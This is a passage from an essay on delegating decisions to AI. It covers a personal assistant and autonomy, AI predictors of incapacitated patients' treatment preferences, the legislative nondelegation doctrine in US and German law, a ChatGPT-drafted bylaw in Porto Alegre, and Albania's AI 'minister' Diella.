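Suppose that delegating also costs her some control over her own life, and that this cost grows faster than the number of choices she delegates. If we measure it in minutes that she would give up to avoid it, her net gain from delegating *n* choices might be:

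10*n* − 0.3*n*²

Delegating one choice leaves her 9.7 minutes better off. Her gain is largest, about 83 minutes, when she delegates 17. If she delegates 34 or more, she is worse off than if she had delegated none. Delegating all fifty saves her 500 minutes, but she loses 750.

In this example, each of the fifty choices can be delegated. Ruth could delegate any 17 of them and be better off. But if she considers each choice separately and assumes she will still make the other 49 herself, she will conclude each time that delegating is harmless.

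Raz's independence condition can miss the problem in the same way. Ruth's assistant might satisfy it on each of the fifty matters and still fail it on the larger matter of how she lives. Specyal makes the related point that legal systems claim authority to regulate all behaviour, but the independence condition rules out authority that broad. Ruth would have to apply the condition to her arrangements as a whole to find the limit.

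The result depends on each further delegation harming Ruth more than the one before. If each did her the same negligible harm, the total harm from fifty would also be negligible. One reason to expect the harm to grow this way is that judgement needs practice. Mill argued that people should sometimes do things themselves even when officials would do them better, because it exercises their judgement. Someone who stops managing her money can still exercise her judgement on other choices, but not if she delegates those too. Choices also inform one another. If Ruth has lunch with a friend, she may learn that he has lost his job and decide to lend him money.

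The empirical evidence is limited. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools scored lower on measures of critical thinking. But this may be because people who dislike thinking critically use AI more, and he acknowledges that the survey did not cover delegation to agents.

The number of choices a person delegates is at best a rough guide to whether she still directs her own life. A monk who has vowed obedience may let his abbot decide almost everything about his day and still be living exactly the life he chose. An assistant that pays the bills and answers routine letters might leave someone with severe depression more able to direct her life. Whether the arrangement serves an aim of the person's own matters more than the number of choices, and Ruth may never have asked herself whether hers does.

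The kind of choice matters too. Raz distinguished conforming to a reason (acting consistently with it) from complying with it, which also requires being moved by it. Ruth's savings grow just as well if she never thinks about them. But if her assistant remembers her friends' birthdays, chooses their presents and answers their messages, her friends get the attention they have reason to expect even though Ruth gives them none.

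### Is it enough that she can stop?

Mill's objection to the slavery contract depends on the slave being unable to leave, whereas Ruth can cancel her assistant tomorrow. Mill quoted with some sympathy Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time, and he thought that people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from any contract outside money matters. If Ruth keeps her assistant when she could easily stop, that is some evidence that it suits her.

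However, the harder it is for her to leave, the weaker this evidence is. After ten years she may not know where her pension is or how to choose a new insurer. If the assistant also selects what she reads, it influences the beliefs she would use to judge it. The company that runs it may be able to change the assistant's behavior at will. Philip Pettit, whose account of domination is covered in a later section, considers such power objectionable even if nobody abuses it.

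Cancelling also would not undo what the assistant had already done. Mill pointed out that someone who encourages others to rely on him acquires obligations that he cannot simply ignore when he changes his mind. If the assistant has promised Ruth's sister that Ruth will look after the children every Friday, and her sister has taken a job relying on this, Ruth can dismiss the assistant but still has to deal with the promise.

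Mateescu therefore treats revocability as only part of what makes delegation legitimate. In his account, users must authorise the delegation and be able to withdraw it, its scope must be limited, and they must be able to understand and challenge what the system does. They must also keep the practical skills needed to supervise it, and he suggests periodic reviews and active confirmations to preserve these. But a user who approves forty actions with one tap each morning reviews them only in name and gets little practice. Ruth would learn more by running her own affairs for a week every few months. If she could not manage, her right to cancel would protect her much less than it appeared to.

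Even if she managed easily without the assistant, she might leave everything to it again until the next trial. Mill's argument would give no reason to interfere, because she would be free to leave and able to cope. Kuflik could still say that too little of her life was her own doing. Whether he was right would depend on what she did with the time the assistant saved her.

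## Treatment choices for patients who cannot speak: proxies and predictive models

A patient in a coma cannot dismiss whoever decides for her. Unlike a marriage or a vote, her treatment can't be left undecided, so the law has to let someone else decide. People disagree about who that should be, and about whether software should replace her family if it predicts her wishes better than they do.

### What she would have chosen and what is good for her

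Under the standard of substituted judgment, a surrogate (the person who decides for the patient) tries to make the decision the patient would have made, while under the best-interests standard, the surrogate tries to do what is best for the patient. Suppose Elena, a retired violinist, has a stroke. An operation would probably save her life but leave her unable to speak or use her hands. Her son believes she would come to find such a life worth living, but he also knows she would have refused the operation. He would therefore consent to it if he followed her best interests as he sees them, but refuse it if he followed substituted judgment.

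*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into the factual question of what the patient would decide in these circumstances if she could, and the moral claim that the surrogate ought to decide the same way. Evidence about how accurate predictions are bears only on the factual question.

In practice the two standards often lead to the same treatment, because a patient's preferences also affect what is good for her. The Mental Capacity Act, for example, uses the best-interests standard but requires decision-makers to consider the person's past wishes. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose using predicted preferences in best-interests decisions as well.

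"What the patient would have decided" is also a less clear standard than it sounds. Suppose a patient always refused injections because needles terrified her. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, would not withhold intravenous drugs from her for that reason. They think a surrogate should follow a patient's deeper values rather than predict what she would have said. This seems humane, but it makes the standard harder to test, because a correct prediction that she would refuse the needle would still be the wrong guide to treating her.

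### How often relatives are right

Researchers usually test surrogates with hypothetical cases. They ask a competent person whether she would want a treatment such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in a given condition, and ask her husband to guess her answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed such studies in 2006, and writers on the subject still rely on their review. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites it for the claim that even close relatives rarely predict a patient's choices with more than 68% accuracy.

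An accuracy figure like 68% has to be compared with a baseline. A coin toss would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. If 68% of people want the treatment, someone who always guesses yes will be right 68% of the time without knowing anything about the patient. The figure also treats both kinds of mistake as equal, although letting someone die who wanted to live may be worse than reviving someone who did not.

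These tests also compare a guess with what a healthy person says about an imagined illness. Nobody can check the guess against what an unconscious patient would want now. Earp and colleagues point out that even if she recovers, her answer then may differ from the one she would have given before she fell ill.

### Predicting from surveys, records and emails

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of a patient preference predictor to 2007, though most people credit the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler, who set it out in detail. They proposed large surveys that would ask people which treatments they would want in various situations and record their age, sex, religion, education, general attitudes and experience of illness. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate how likely a patient was to want a given treatment.

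Critics replied that this would treat Elena according to what other women of her age and background want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing a personalised version, the P4. They would fine-tune a large language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records, questionnaires, interviews and perhaps social media posts. Doctors or relatives could then ask it which treatment she would prefer, and it could also give reasons for them to check. In one of their examples, the system cites an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate.

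The P4's proposers intend it to give surrogates and doctors further evidence, and they want institutions to keep those people responsible for the decision. As of April 2026, they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version under development in Singapore as a "patient co-pilot" that would learn a person's priorities by taking her through structured scenarios.

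The best evidence so far comes from a simpler system. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model from demographic data, a second from data that health records would probably contain, and a third from richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's answers more accurately than those people's partners did. The highest average accuracy was 70.6%, barely above the usual figure for relatives, but the comparison with partners is more informative because it concerns the same people and the same question.

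In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports a similar result for GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. After seeing sample answers, the model predicted further treatment choices with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten and then levelled off, so more examples of this sort may not help much.

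Earp and colleagues hope for better results from long interviews. They cite a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's answers to a general social survey about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues say that 85% accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. But the 85% is the simulations' accuracy divided by the people's own consistency. If people repeated their own answers 80% of the time, the simulations would have matched 68% of them (0.85 × 0.80), which is no better than the relatives did. A person's own consistency also limits how reliably anyone can predict her answers.

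### An AI agent as proxy

In advance care planning, people state what treatment they would want if they later became unable to speak for themselves. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) built an experimental AI proxy for this purpose, ACPAgent, using the language model GPT-4o. They tried it in four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 41 to 68. Six had, or had previously had, a life-limiting illness, and six could not name anyone they trusted to be their proxy.

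Each participant first entered the activities that mattered most to them, their goals for care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives quarrelling over resuscitation. In each scenario, they decided whether they would want CPR, and then saw ACPAgent's recommendation and its reasons. They said whether they agreed and what it had overlooked, and the researchers added these comments to the instructions for the next round.

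Participants agreed with ACPAgent's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but in nine of those they had chosen the opposite before seeing it. ACPAgent therefore matched only 56 of the 75 original choices (74.7%). In those nine cases, its reasons may have expressed what participants really wanted, or a fluent argument may have persuaded them. An unconscious patient cannot read the recommendation and change their mind, so the lower figure is the better guide to how such a proxy would perform.

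The study by Sim and colleagues gives little evidence that personal details improved the predictions. Based on the answers they list, always predicting the majority's choice in each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 choices (70.7%), close to the 74.7% achieved with those details. The majority rule has the advantage of hindsight, since it uses the participants' own answers, and 15 people are too few to settle much.

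Participants disagreed about whether a bot, ACPAgent, should make treatment decisions for patients who cannot speak. One woman said she would prefer the bot to doctors, because she believed the law required them to resuscitate her, and sometimes to relatives "that want you to live no matter what". A man recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but that in the panic of her last hours he had told the doctor the wrong thing. Another man thought the decision so painful that "the bot cannot make it", although he had agreed with ACPAgent in four scenarios out of five. He also said his trust would depend on who owned the bot. Several participants wanted a doctor or relative to have the final say.

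One widow chose CPR in most scenarios, even though she believed it rarely works, because she wanted her children to know that somebody had tried. A model that used only her attitudes to pain and survival would probably have predicted her choices incorrectly.

### Is a correct prediction a choice?

Correctly predicting that Elena would refuse does not mean she has refused, just as a husband who correctly predicts that his wife would consent does not have her consent. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, similarly argues that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than giving the "right" treatment. He is surely correct about patients who can speak. A surgeon who operated on a conscious woman without asking her would wrong her, even if she would have chosen that exact operation.

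However, Elena lost her chance to choose because of the stroke, not because of her surrogate. When her son decides for her, he estimates what she would have wanted, as the software does, so he doesn't exercise her choice either. If the objection rules out the software, it also rules out her son, and nobody could use substituted judgment. Earp and colleagues claim only that following her earlier preferences respects her *former* autonomy. Annoni would rather justify predictors by other benefits, such as honouring her unique identity and easing the burden on her family.

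This reply seems right, but it leaves out a difference between surrogates. If Elena appointed her son as her attorney while she was well, she delegated in the strict sense, because his decisions rest on her choice. If he steps in only because he is her next of kin, he represents her without her having delegated anything. But if the law allowed it, she could also appoint software. The constitutive argument therefore gives a surrogate the patient chose a better claim than one she did not choose, and it has no bearing on whether the surrogate has to be human.

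Elena could also use the prediction to make her own decision in advance. Earp and colleagues discuss a proposal by Ballantyne and Style to have the P4 draft an advance directive, a document setting out a person's wishes about future treatment. If Elena corrected and approved the draft while she was competent, the directive would express her decision. She could write one without the P4, but Earp and colleagues see a need for the software because campaigns have had little success in persuading people to plan ahead. They also cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals.

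Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, object on different grounds. They think respect for autonomy depends on how the decision is made and what kind of agent makes it. They argue that a surrogate should understand the patient's personal reasons for her preferences, which requires a shared history with her. This is an owed-decision argument, and it would apply even if the software were more accurate. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a patient wants treatment even if nobody knows why, and that relatives' poor record of predicting patients' preferences suggests few of them have this understanding.

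The second part of that reply misses the point if the understanding matters for its own sake. But the argument from shared history would also count against a court-appointed guardian who had never met Elena, and would be little help to a patient with no friends or family. Elena's own view of who should decide should carry more weight. She might prefer her son to decide, even if he would sometimes get it wrong where a stranger or a computer would get it right. If so, substituted judgment itself favours the son, because the preferences it follows include her preference about who decides. For the same reason, it could favour the software if the patient had not spoken to her son for twenty years, since she might well prefer it.

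Keeping the son formally in charge may not be enough to give her what she wanted. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues, quoted by Earp and colleagues, worry that a family facing a terrible decision will struggle to resist a number that looks like the answer. If the son always signs what the software recommends, his review is only nominal. Earp and colleagues suggest letting families decline to see the prediction, unless the patient is known to have wanted it used. It would also help to tell him that the best Swiss model was wrong about three people in ten.

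### When choosing harms the chooser

The arguments so far treat the power to decide as something worth keeping. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people are sometimes better off giving it away. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some choices are tragic. Two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other, so whoever chooses is left with a moral "taint".
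2. People cope by pretending that there is no conflict, by handing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Each strategy has costs.
3. Handing the choice to another person may only move the burden on to them. A machine can take over the choice without suffering.
4. So it is sometimes better to let a machine choose, even if this creates a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody is responsible for the result.

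Danaher's examples include doctors who had to allocate scarce ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic. His argument implies that if a machine chose exactly as well as the doctor, the doctor's distress would be a reason to let the machine choose. He claims only that delegation to machines is sometimes justified, and he accepts that some systems could make tragic choices harder to bear.

*Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) offers some evidence that choosing harms the person who chooses. It draws on interviews with French and American parents whose newborn babies had died after life support was withdrawn. In France doctors typically made the decision, while in the United States parents did. The American parents expressed more guilt and doubt about what had happened. Yet people in the research who disliked making such decisions also resented giving up the option.

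The interviews cannot show that choosing caused the difference, because France and the United States differ in many other ways, including what parents expect of doctors. They also concern delegation to doctors rather than machines, which suggests the best answer to Danaher. The French parents may have coped better because someone they trusted had taken responsibility, could explain the decision and would accept any anger they felt. If a machine had decided and left a responsibility gap, they would have had nobody to ask. Parents who chose to let a machine decide might also blame themselves for that choice, which the French parents did not have to make.

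Danaher can fairly reply that the doctors then carry the burden. But a machine would not take the tragic choice entirely out of human hands, because a newborn has never had wishes for software to predict. Someone would have to decide in advance how the software should weigh survival against suffering, for children they had never seen. A gentler arrangement is for the doctor to recommend a course and take responsibility for it, while the parents keep the right to object.

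Elena's son is in a different position, because much of his distress may come from not knowing what she wanted. A good prediction could ease that doubt and still leave him responsible. Danaher's kind of relief would require taking that responsibility away from him, which Earp and colleagues want hospitals to prevent.

A patient can also spare her family by deciding in advance, as the widow in Singapore was trying to do. Her children and doctors would still have to judge whether her instructions fitted what had happened to her, but they would not have to wonder whether she wanted them to try.

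## Law-making: may a legislature give its power away?

Elena could choose who should decide about her treatment because the decision was hers. But a legislature can make decisions that bind millions of people only because those people, or their constitution, gave it the power. The authority argument therefore applies most naturally to legislatures.

### Locke and Rousseau

Locke, in the *Second Treatise*, held that a legislature must govern by settled, published laws, aim at the public good, and raise no taxes without the people's consent. He added, in section 141, that it cannot transfer its law-making power to anyone else:

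1. Only the people can decide who makes laws for them.
2. A legislature has only the power that the people granted it.
3. They granted it a power "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators".
4. So it cannot place that power in other hands.

Suppose an elected assembly votes to let a retired judge, who is wiser than any of its members, make all the country's laws. Locke's objection applies even if her laws are excellent. The people could give her the power themselves by changing the constitution. On Locke's view, winning an election would probably not be enough, because voters who choose a legislature's members have not agreed to replace the legislature.

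The third premise is the most open to dispute. Hardly anyone has ever granted a legislature its power in the way Locke imagined, so in practice people look to the constitution to see what the legislature may do, and a constitution can permit delegation. The argument also depends on what counts as making a legislator. A parliament that sets a speed limit and lets officials choose where to put the signs has plainly not made them legislators. It may have done so if it only tells them to "make the roads safe" and they can fine people for breaking whatever rules they write.

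Rousseau went further. In *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*, he argued that a people can hand over power but not will. He meant the general will, which is roughly what the citizens as a body want when they aim at their common good. He thought a people could say that it wants what a certain man wants today, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow, because it is absurd for a will to bind itself for the future.

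In *Deputies or Representatives*, he concluded that deputies are stewards who can settle nothing finally, and that a law the people have not ratified in person is not a law. He wrote that the English were free only while electing members of Parliament. But he thought the executive could and should act for the people in applying their laws.

Locke's argument bars a parliament from appointing a substitute to make laws, but Rousseau's implies that the parliament is itself a substitute for the people. Because Rousseau's argument is constitutive, no grant of permission could enable the House of Commons to make law. Anyone who uses it against law-making by machines therefore has to reject law-making by elected legislatures too. The argument may even be less restrictive for machines, since a law that software drafted and citizens ratified in a referendum would meet Rousseau's condition, while an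 Act that members of Parliament wrote and passed themselves would not.

Rousseau doubted that a people could govern itself this way unless its state was very small, and most democrats have accepted representation. Locke's argument has had more influence on modern law.

### The intelligible principle

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative powers to Congress, and the courts infer that Congress may not delegate them, a rule known as the nondelegation doctrine. But Congress cannot foresee every detail, so it leaves many decisions to the President and federal agencies, and judges have to decide when it has delegated too much.

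U.S. courts still use a test from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had let the President adjust import duties to offset differences between American and foreign production costs, and an importer of barium dioxide challenged the higher rate. The Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" for the President to follow.

Congress has failed this test in only two cases, both in 1935. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress had let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, without saying when he should do so. In *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, it had let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, often drafted by trade associations.

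The doctrine seemed about to revive in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had left the Attorney General to specify how a new registration law applied to people convicted of sex offences before it passed. The Court upheld the law, but only because four justices read it as requiring him to register those people as soon as feasible, and a fifth voted with them while saying he was open to reconsidering the doctrine. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) counts four justices in *Gundy* who signalled support for a stricter rule, and says the next major case disappointed those who had hoped for one.

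That case, the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a charge on American phone bills. Congress requires telecommunications companies to pay into a fund that subsidises services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much they pay. Each quarter it divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue from interstate and international calls. In the first quarter of 2022 the result was 25.2%, so each company owed about a quarter of that revenue. Consumers' Research, a campaign group, argued that Congress had given away its power to tax.

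The justices upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, and that it had done both. The FCC had to raise a "sufficient" amount, which meant enough to cover the subsidies and no more. It could subsidise only services that were affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used by a substantial majority of households.

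Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought that Congress must set a tax rate itself, or at least a cap. He pointed out that the rate had risen from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025 without any change to the statute. He acknowledged that part of the rise came from shrinking call revenue, but spending had also nearly doubled after adjusting for inflation. Kagan replied that a numerical cap could be worthless. Under Gorsuch's rule, she argued, Congress could let the FCC collect anything up to $5 trillion, but could not tell it to collect only what a carefully defined programme needed.

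Kagan is right that a number need not constrain anyone, but Gorsuch's view is closer to Locke's. Locke thought that taxes in particular required the consent of the people or their representatives, but his argument does not settle how much a representative must decide before she has consented to a tax. The dispute is then about degree rather than principle, as Justice Scalia once put it.

The Supreme Court avoided the same problem in February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs on almost all imports under a 1977 law that lets the President "regulate" importation in an emergency. Six justices held that the law did not authorise tariffs at all, so they did not have to decide whether Congress could have delegated that much power. Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress may delegate a hugely important decision,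 but judges presume that it has not done so unless it has clearly said so.

Justice Thomas quoted Locke's section 141 in his dissent but still sided with the President. He thinks the bar on delegation covers only "core legislative power", meaning the power to make rules under which people can lose their life, liberty or property. In his view, importing goods was historically a privilege, so Congress could let the President tax imports.

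### Private companies and rubber stamps

US courts also apply a separate rule to the delegation of government power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests were often opposed to those of the people bound by their decisions.

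That reason concerns bias, so it would not apply to a company with no stake in the outcome. But in 2025 the Supreme Court described the rule more broadly, as a ban on letting non-governmental bodies govern. Justice Jackson doubted, in a separate opinion, that the Constitution contains such a rule. The debate about private prisons involves the same uncertainty about what is wrong with private power.

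The FCC relies on a private non-profit company to estimate the fund's costs and add up the revenue figures. Consumers' Research argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the results. Kagan answered that the company's figures had no effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given". She relied on *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), in which coal companies proposed prices and a government agency could accept, reject or change them.

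In effect, the Court accepted nominal review as enough to defeat a constitutional challenge. Kagan gave a reasonable explanation for why judges should not count how often an agency rejects a company's estimates. Rejections may be rare because officials have already discussed the estimates informally, or because the company's task is so narrow that there is little to dispute. This explanation fits the estimates well, but it would not fit an agency that let a contractor choose which services to subsidise and then signed whatever it sent. Such an agency would keep its legal power but stop using the judgment that Congress wanted when it gave the agency the decision.

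### What the German parliament must decide itself

Under Article 80 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, parliament may authorise ministers to make binding ordinances, but the statute must specify the content, purpose and extent of the power. Germany had experienced much broader delegation in 1933, when the Reichstag passed an Enabling Act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag's approval.

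The Federal Constitutional Court has also developed a rule that parliament itself must decide essential matters, especially where basic rights are at stake. In 2003 the court ruled on the case of Fereshta Ludin, a Muslim teacher whom the authorities in Baden-Württemberg had refused a post because she would not take off her headscarf in class. It held that officials could not ban teachers from wearing headscarves in class without a clear basis in statute, but it left the state legislature free to pass such a law.

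The American test is mainly about how much guidance the legislature has given, while the German rule is about which questions it must answer itself. The German court has also given a reason that Locke did not, which is that a parliamentary debate lets the opposition and the public take part. Even a wise official who reached the same decision in her office would deny them that chance.

But the rule leaves room for experts. In the 1978 *Kalkar* case, on a fast breeder reactor, the court held that parliament had to make the basic decision to allow nuclear power. Parliament could then require precautions in line with "the state of science and technology" and leave officials to work out what that meant, since fixed technical rules would soon be out of date. Deciding what is essential is hard, and critics complain that judges can only do it case by case.

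### Objections to the American doctrine

Some historians of American law deny that the founders believed in a nondelegation doctrine. *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), by Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley, argues that people at the time objected to a legislature permanently giving up its power, but not to its authorising others to make rules under a law it could repeal. On this reading, Locke's section 141 forbids abdication but not ordinary delegation.

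Early statutes give them some support. Justice Kavanaugh listed several in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*. In 1790 Congress let officials grant patents for inventions they considered "sufficiently useful and important", and in 1794 it let the President impose embargoes whenever he thought public safety required it.

Thomas's distinction is one reply, since patents and foreign trade did not threaten anyone's existing rights. But Kavanaugh's list also includes a 1798 law that let federal commissioners change property tax assessments as seemed "just and equitable", and property tax is much closer to the core of legislative power. Gorsuch treats such taxes as a special case because the Constitution requires Congress to divide them among the states by population, which makes a single national rate practically impossible.

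Ilan Wurman replied to Mortenson and Bagley in *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021). He pointed to a 1791 debate in which members of the House objected that they could not let the President choose mail routes, and the House kept the choice for itself. Yet the resulting Act of 1792 gave the Postmaster General some discretion over routes, so both sides can cite the episode. The founders probably agreed that delegation had some limit but not on where it lay.

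Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made a more radical objection in *Interring the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2002). They argued that Congress uses its legislative power when it authorises an agency to make rules, and the agency uses executive power when it follows the statute, so no legislative power is transferred. In their view, Congress would violate the Constitution only if it let outsiders vote on bills or exercise the other formal powers of its members.

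Larry Alexander and Saikrishna Prakash replied that Congress could then pass a one-line statute letting the President make any rule he liked. This seems a decisive objection to Posner and Vermeule's rule as a complete account of the authority argument. A treasurer who gives her brother the cheque book and tells him to spend as he sees fit has given away her office, even if she keeps the title.

There is also a practical case for broad delegation. Congress has 535 members and could not set every drug dose or aircraft standard, so a strict nondelegation doctrine might leave many dangers unregulated. Opponents answer that delegation lets legislators take credit for popular aims and blame agencies for the burdens of pursuing them. Both arguments concern results, so they help settle how much a legislature should delegate, but not whether it has the right to.

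### Giving an AI model a principle to follow

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) applies this body of law to governing AI. Legislatures have long had to oversee agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their purpose, and people who use AI systems to regulate AI will face the same difficulty. Caputo suggests giving the systems limited tasks, with guidance like an intelligible principle, and perhaps making some areas non-delegable. The systems would also have to give reasons and respond to public comments. He warns against refusing expert help altogether, since Congress could not do its agencies' work itself.

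In one of his examples, an AI system proposes the level of risk at which a new model needs comprehensive safety tests, and an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal. In another, a company lets AI decide where to direct its safety testers, but a person must approve very large changes.

Most of these safeguards guard against the AI deciding badly or pursuing the wrong aims, so the case for them would be weaker if the AI were reliable enough. Public participation is an exception, because Caputo values it partly for the legitimacy it gives. The authority argument also applies unevenly to his examples, since a company that lets software assign its testers is delegating its own power, while a regulator's power comes from the public.

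The duty to give reasons may be hard to transfer to a language model, because agencies have to give the actual reasons for their decisions and a model can produce a plausible explanation that had little to do with its answer. Caputo hopes that techniques for inspecting a model's workings could eventually give people more assurance that the stated reasons are the real ones than they get from human officials. If those techniques fail, a court could still check the argument in a written explanation, but not whether the model relied on it.

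Cary Coglianese and David Lehr were more confident in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), where they argued that agencies could use machine learning without breaching the nondelegation doctrine. Such a system needs a mathematically defined objective, so officials have to state its goal more precisely than Congress usually states the goals it gives them. Software also has no business interests of its own, which removes the worry in *Carter Coal*, although the company that supplies it may have such interests.

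Precision alone does not show who has made the policy. Suppose the FCC asks a model to choose between two subsidy plans. Plan A makes phone service very affordable for a few households, and Plan B makes it fairly affordable for many. The officials score each plan from 0 to 1 on affordability, *a*, and on coverage, *c*, and tell the model to pick the plan with the higher value of

*wa* + (1 − *w*)*c*

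where *w* is the weight on affordability. If Plan A scores 0.9 and 0.5, and Plan B scores 0.6 and 0.9, the model will choose A when *w* is above about 0.57 and B when it is below. Kagan acknowledged that the FCC may have to strike this kind of balance, and Congress did not supply a weight. If the commissioners choose *w* after considering what it means for rural families, they have made the decision and the model only executes it. If an engineer picks 0.5 because it is a round number, the engineer has made it, probably without noticing.

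Today's language models make this easier to miss. Officials can give one the statute in plain English and ask for a plan, without supplying a formula. The model then has to balance affordability against coverage itself, and there may be no record of the weight it gave each.

Strictly, the intelligible-principle test applies to what Congress wrote, so a statute passes or fails regardless of who carries it out. An AI model could also follow the principle, perhaps more consistently than a changing group of commissioners. But this would show only that Congress had kept the law-making to itself, not that the FCC could pass on the discretion Congress gave it. Gorsuch noted that Congress had never expressly authorised the agency to outsource its work even to the non-profit company, though the challengers did not press the point.

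Someone also has to answer for the result. Kavanaugh asked whom voters are supposed to blame when an agency outside the President's control makes a bad decision. Voters can blame commissioners who adopt a model's plan and defend it as their own. But if the commissioners say that the model chose the plan and they had no reason to interfere, voters no longer have anyone who will answer for it, and a better plan would not make up for that loss.

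### A bylaw written by ChatGPT

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to draft a bill that would stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. The Associated Press reported that he submitted the draft unchanged and did not tell his 35 colleagues that ChatGPT had written it. They passed it unanimously, and he revealed how it was written after it took effect. The council's president at first called this a dangerous precedent.

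On Locke's argument, Rosário did not give away any legislative power. The councillors had the text in front of them and voted for it, just as legislators vote for bills drafted by civil servants or lobbyists. He had also chosen the policy himself. His colleagues might fairly complain about the secrecy, because they might have read the bill more carefully if they had known. But their votes would have counted just as much if they had read none of it, as must often happen with long bills.

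The case would be different if a model had added something nobody asked for, such as a deadline for replacing the meters, and no councillor had noticed. The deadline would be law, but no legislator would have decided on it. Human drafters can also add a clause unnoticed. The risk grows if legislators rely on AI both to write bills and to summarise them, because the same omission could then appear in the bill and its summary.

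A bill can also refer to a model instead of using text the model wrote. If a council asks a model to calculate water charges, reads the resulting table and enacts it, the council has set the charges. If it instead enacts that residents must pay whatever the model calculates each year, it has agreed to charges that no member has seen, and the company that runs the model could change them with a software update. Rousseau's remark about tomorrow's will fits this bylaw, even if one rejects his view of parliaments. The council could reduce the problem by writing the formula into the bylaw and letting the model supply only the figures, or by voting on the new charges every year.

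## Albania's AI minister and Arendt's account of action and rule by nobody

The councillors in Porto Alegre voted for the text that ChatGPT had drafted, so the law was still their decision. In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and take over awarding public contracts. This sounded like a much bigger transfer of power.

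Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), a German-born political theorist, argued that nobody can act politically through a substitute, and that a government in which nobody answers for decisions is a kind of tyranny. These are two different reasons to object to such an arrangement, and how far either applies to Diella depends on what Rama actually handed over.

### What Rama announced and what the decrees did

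Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. It appeared as a woman in traditional dress. The government's own page about Diella, reproduced in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, reports 972,000 interactions by September and 36,000 documents bearing its digital seal.

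bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025) dates the announcement to 11 September. According to Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025), Rama promised to entrust Diella with all decisions on public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. He said this would make tenders "100-percent corruption-free".

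The legal documents were much more modest and gave Diella no task. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by decree 331 of 12 September and the other ministers by decree 333 of 15 September. As Radio Nacional (2026) reports their wording, both provide that the Prime Minister is also responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister of AI, "Diella". Even so, Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* described them as creating a virtual ministry headed by an AI minister.

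On 18 September Rama had a video of the avatar played in parliament. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* quotes him saying that the decree had made Diella part of his own responsibilities. In the video, the avatar answered critics who had called it unconstitutional because it was not human. The Greek report *Αλβανία*, from Dnews, adds that the avatar promised to help people rather than replace them. Dawn noted that it was unclear who or what had produced the speech.

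Rama had therefore described Diella both as deciding tenders and as something he was responsible for running. He would be delegating a great deal if Diella decided tenders, but he might be delegating nothing if he was only running new software.

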